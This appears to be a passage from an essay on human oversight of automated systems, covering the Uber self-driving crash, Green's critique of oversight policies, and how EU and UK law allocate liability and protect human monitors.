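Elish's concept only partly fits Vasquez. She had a working brake and a clear view of the road but chose to watch something else, so she did not take the blame for something beyond her control. But she did not decide to switch off Volvo's braking, delay Uber's or remove her colleague. The strongest complaint is that she alone faced criminal punishment for a crash to which Uber's decisions had contributed. Elish was writing about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, though she expected those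 perceptions to influence courts and official inquiries.

Sterz and colleagues' conditions for moral responsibility help separate the operator's share of blame from the company's. Vasquez had power over the car and could have seen the danger by looking up, so her responsibility depends on self-control. Her mind might have wandered on an empty road through no fault of her own, but she could have left the television programme off. Uber could foresee both kinds of inattention, and its own records showed that operators used their phones.

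### Does requiring a monitor make a bad system acceptable?

A monitor may also make it easier to introduce a system that nobody should have approved. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents and found two flaws in them. The first is that they assume people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, although most of the research he reviewed suggests that people can't reliably do this. The second is that the presence of a human still reassures the public and lets managers and vendors pass responsibility down to frontline staff.

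One of his examples is a wrongful arrest in Detroit, where police relied on a false match from a facial recognition system. The police chief and the companies that supplied the technology blamed the investigators. Yet the chief had said the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The investigators did careless work, but they had not chosen to buy such a system or to use it on suspects.

Green thinks courts can make the same mistake. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a tool that scores the risk that a defendant will reoffend, as long as they used their own discretion in sentencing. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green argues that this is contradictory, because there is no reason to use the score if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and if it is allowed to, the judge's discretion doesn't fix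 the faults that worried the court.

Green's evidence applies only partly to monitors. He defines human oversight as a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular decision, so most of his examples involve people who review individual decisions. His argument about responsibility applies more easily, because it concerns what managers gain from having a human involved. A benefits authority could reassure claimants that a trained person was watching the system, then blame that person when it failed.

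He wants to reverse the burden of proof, not to remove the humans and let algorithms run alone. Before using an algorithm, a government agency would have to show that the use does not violate basic rights, that the algorithm is reliable enough for the stakes, and that the decision does not depend too heavily on individual discretion. If the agency planned to rely on human oversight, it would also need experimental evidence that people could do the job, ideally from tests on laypeople first and then on the staff who would do it. The public or an elected body would then review the case and could refuse permission.

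Under this test, the benefits office could reach a different answer for each type of claim. A fixed rule may settle whether a full-time student qualifies for a payment. Green accepts that a trustworthy algorithm can make such decisions with a person mainly supervising, and that too much human involvement could make the results worse. It takes discretion to decide whether a family's circumstances amount to exceptional hardship, so humans should decide unless research shows that the algorithm helps them. The authority could keep its monitor for the first type of claim, but could not use her presence to justify automating the second.

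Sterz and colleagues read the evidence less pessimistically. They point to cases where operators caught automated errors, and to designs that use people more selectively. In one design, the system produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set contains a single answer, the system acts on it; otherwise a person chooses from the set. This made the joint decisions more accurate on some tasks. It is a good reply to the claim that human involvement can't help, but a weaker defence of monitoring, because the person never sees the cases where the system acts on a single wrong answer.

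Gaube and colleagues accept much of Green's argument. They warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. Their layered framework is meant to address this by dividing the work among several people. They say researchers still need to work out what to do when effective oversight is impossible, while Green argues that the system should not be used in that case.

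The two sides disagree less about whether oversight often fails than about who should bear the risk while the evidence is missing. Because faults are rare, a fair test of a monitor can take a year, and under Green's rule officials would meanwhile keep making decisions that the algorithm might have made better. But an agency can run much of the test on a copy of the system before anyone depends on it. Under the same rule, Uber would have had to produce evidence that one operator could stay attentive, and the phone violations it had already found would have counted against that claim.

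### Who the law holds responsible

No single European law decides who answers for a missed failure. Several people and organisations can be responsible for the same one:

| Who | Main legal basis | What they may have to answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | AI Act | choosing an unsuitable monitor, or not giving her the training, authority and support she needs |
| Provider or manufacturer | AI Act and product liability law | a system that people cannot oversee, or a defect that injures someone |
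| Employer | national civil law | harm that employees negligently cause in their work |
| Monitor | criminal law, professional rules and the employment contract | her own negligence or misconduct |

Once Article 26 of the AI Act applies to a system, a deployer that breaches it can face a fine of up to €15 million or, for larger companies, 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover if that is more. Each member state decides whether and how much to fine its own public authorities, so a benefits authority may face no fine. These fines do not compensate anyone. A claimant who was paid too little would normally appeal against the decision, and her appeal would not depend on whether a monitor had been careless.

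The new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI systems, and will give people injured by a product a stronger claim against its manufacturer. Member states must apply it to products that enter the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was negligent. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) points out that the Directive also requires companies to disclose evidence and lets courts presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, in certain cases, such as when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

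The Directive prevents manufacturers from using a monitor as a crumple zone in one respect. If a defect and a third party's mistake together cause an injury, the manufacturer still owes the victim full compensation. Suppose a self-driving car sold in Europe has a defect like the one in Tempe and hits a pedestrian while its safety operator is looking at her phone. The manufacturer cannot reduce the pedestrian's compensation on the grounds that the operator should have braked, although national law may let it recover part of the money from the operator's employer. If the operator is also injured, a court may reduce her compensation because of her carelessness.

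A victim could also argue that the product was defective because it relied on an attentive human. The Directive defines a defective product as one that lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and courts must take reasonably foreseeable use into account. After decades of research on vigilance, a manufacturer would find it hard to argue that an operator's distraction was unforeseeable. Courts have yet to decide how far to accept this argument.

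The Directive would not help most of the benefits office's claimants, because it covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data, but not purely financial losses. If the system underpaid a family and they lost their home as a result, they could not use the Directive to recover the missing benefits from the software company. The Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in February 2025.

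Contracts can fill some of the gaps between organisations. The benefits authority could make the software company promise compensation if people turn out to be unable to oversee the system. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, argues that such promises matter because buyers can't see whether human oversight works, especially while the AI performs well. A provider that has to pay for failures has a reason to make oversight work. But courts may refuse to enforce a very large penalty, and the promise is worth little if the provider lacks the money or insurance to honour it.

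Employers generally have to compensate other people for harm that their staff negligently cause at work, though the rules differ between countries. An employer may try to recover the money from the employee. German courts limit how much it can recover according to the employee's degree of fault, and an employee who was only slightly negligent pays nothing. A monitor who overlooks an ambiguous alert is therefore much better protected than one who watches television on duty.

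Criminal liability is harder to spread across an organisation, because prosecutors usually have to prove that a particular person was at fault. That is easier to prove against an operator who was recorded looking at her phone than against the managers who decided to use one operator instead of two, since several managers may have been involved and each may have known only part of the risk. Some countries have offences designed for this problem. In the United Kingdom, for example, prosecutors can charge a company with corporate manslaughter if a gross failure in the way it organised its activities caused a death and senior management played a substantial part in that failure.

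Whether a monitor can face professional discipline depends on her profession. A doctor who ignores an obvious error by a diagnostic system may lose her licence, but a data analyst who watches benefit payments normally has no licence to lose. A qualified expert hired as a monitor therefore has more at stake personally, which may make her more careful but also makes her more convenient to blame.

### Protecting the person in the driver's seat

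The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates the role of "user-in-charge" for a person who sits in a self-driving car and could take control but is not driving. While the car drives itself, she cannot be prosecuted for offences that arise from the way it drives, such as speeding or going through a red light. The company that obtained authorisation for the self-driving system answers to the regulator for how the car drives.

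If the car asks her to take over, she must do so within a set period, after which she is responsible for the driving again. She must therefore stay fit to drive and able to respond. Even while the immunity applies, she remains responsible for matters unrelated to how the car moves, such as insurance.

This immunity would not have helped Vasquez, because it covers a user-in-charge, who does not have to monitor the car. Under the Act, a car counts as driving itself only if nobody has to watch it or the road in order to intervene immediately. Anyone who does have to watch is legally the driver and has a driver's usual liability.

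That makes responsibility clear, but it doesn't protect the people with the hardest monitoring task. A driver who supervises a car that makes one serious mistake a year is as liable as one whose car has no automation, even though staying alert is much harder for her. A manufacturer might also prefer to sell its system as driver assistance and leave the liability with its customers. The Act partly addresses this by restricting marketing that could make drivers believe an assistance system can drive itself.

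The main scheme still needs detailed regulations. In 2025 the government announced that it would allow small pilots of driverless passenger services from spring 2026 and implement the full Act in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, the user-in-charge immunity would still be unavailable at the end of 2026.

### Protecting monitors who step in

A monitor can also get into trouble for pausing a system needlessly. The AI Act requires deployers to give her authority and support, but it does not expressly forbid them from dismissing her for using that authority. It extends the EU's whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act, but pausing a system is not the same as reporting a breach.

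The EU's Platform Work Directive goes further for people who monitor automated systems at companies such as delivery and ride-hailing platforms. These systems assign jobs, set pay and suspend workers' accounts. Article 10 requires a platform to have enough staff to oversee them effectively. These staff must have the competence, training and authority they need, including the authority to override automated decisions. The platform may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise penalise them for doing this work.

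Suppose a delivery platform's software gives fewer jobs to couriers who turned down orders during a storm. A monitor overrides the software because the roads were dangerous, and deliveries fall behind. The platform can't lawfully punish her for the override. Her protection would be much less clear if she overrode decisions to favour her friends, since that is hardly part of her function. Article 10 doesn't excuse a monitor who fails to notice the problem.

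The Directive also places duties on the platform itself. At least every two years, the platform must evaluate how automated decisions affect its workers, with their representatives involved. If this reveals a high risk of discrimination, the platform must take steps that can include changing the system or stopping its use. A human must also make, rather than just monitor, any decision to suspend or close a worker's account.

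Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law, and a monitor's protection depends on whether her country has done so. If it has not, she generally cannot enforce Article 10 against a private employer, because an EU directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. She would have to rely on ordinary employment law. The Commission could take her government to court for missing the deadline.

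The Directive does not cover the benefits monitor, but the authority that employs her could write the same protection into her contract. This would place little burden on the authority, and she would no longer need to be almost certain of a fault before risking a pause in the system. The authority could still discipline her for watching television when she should be monitoring.
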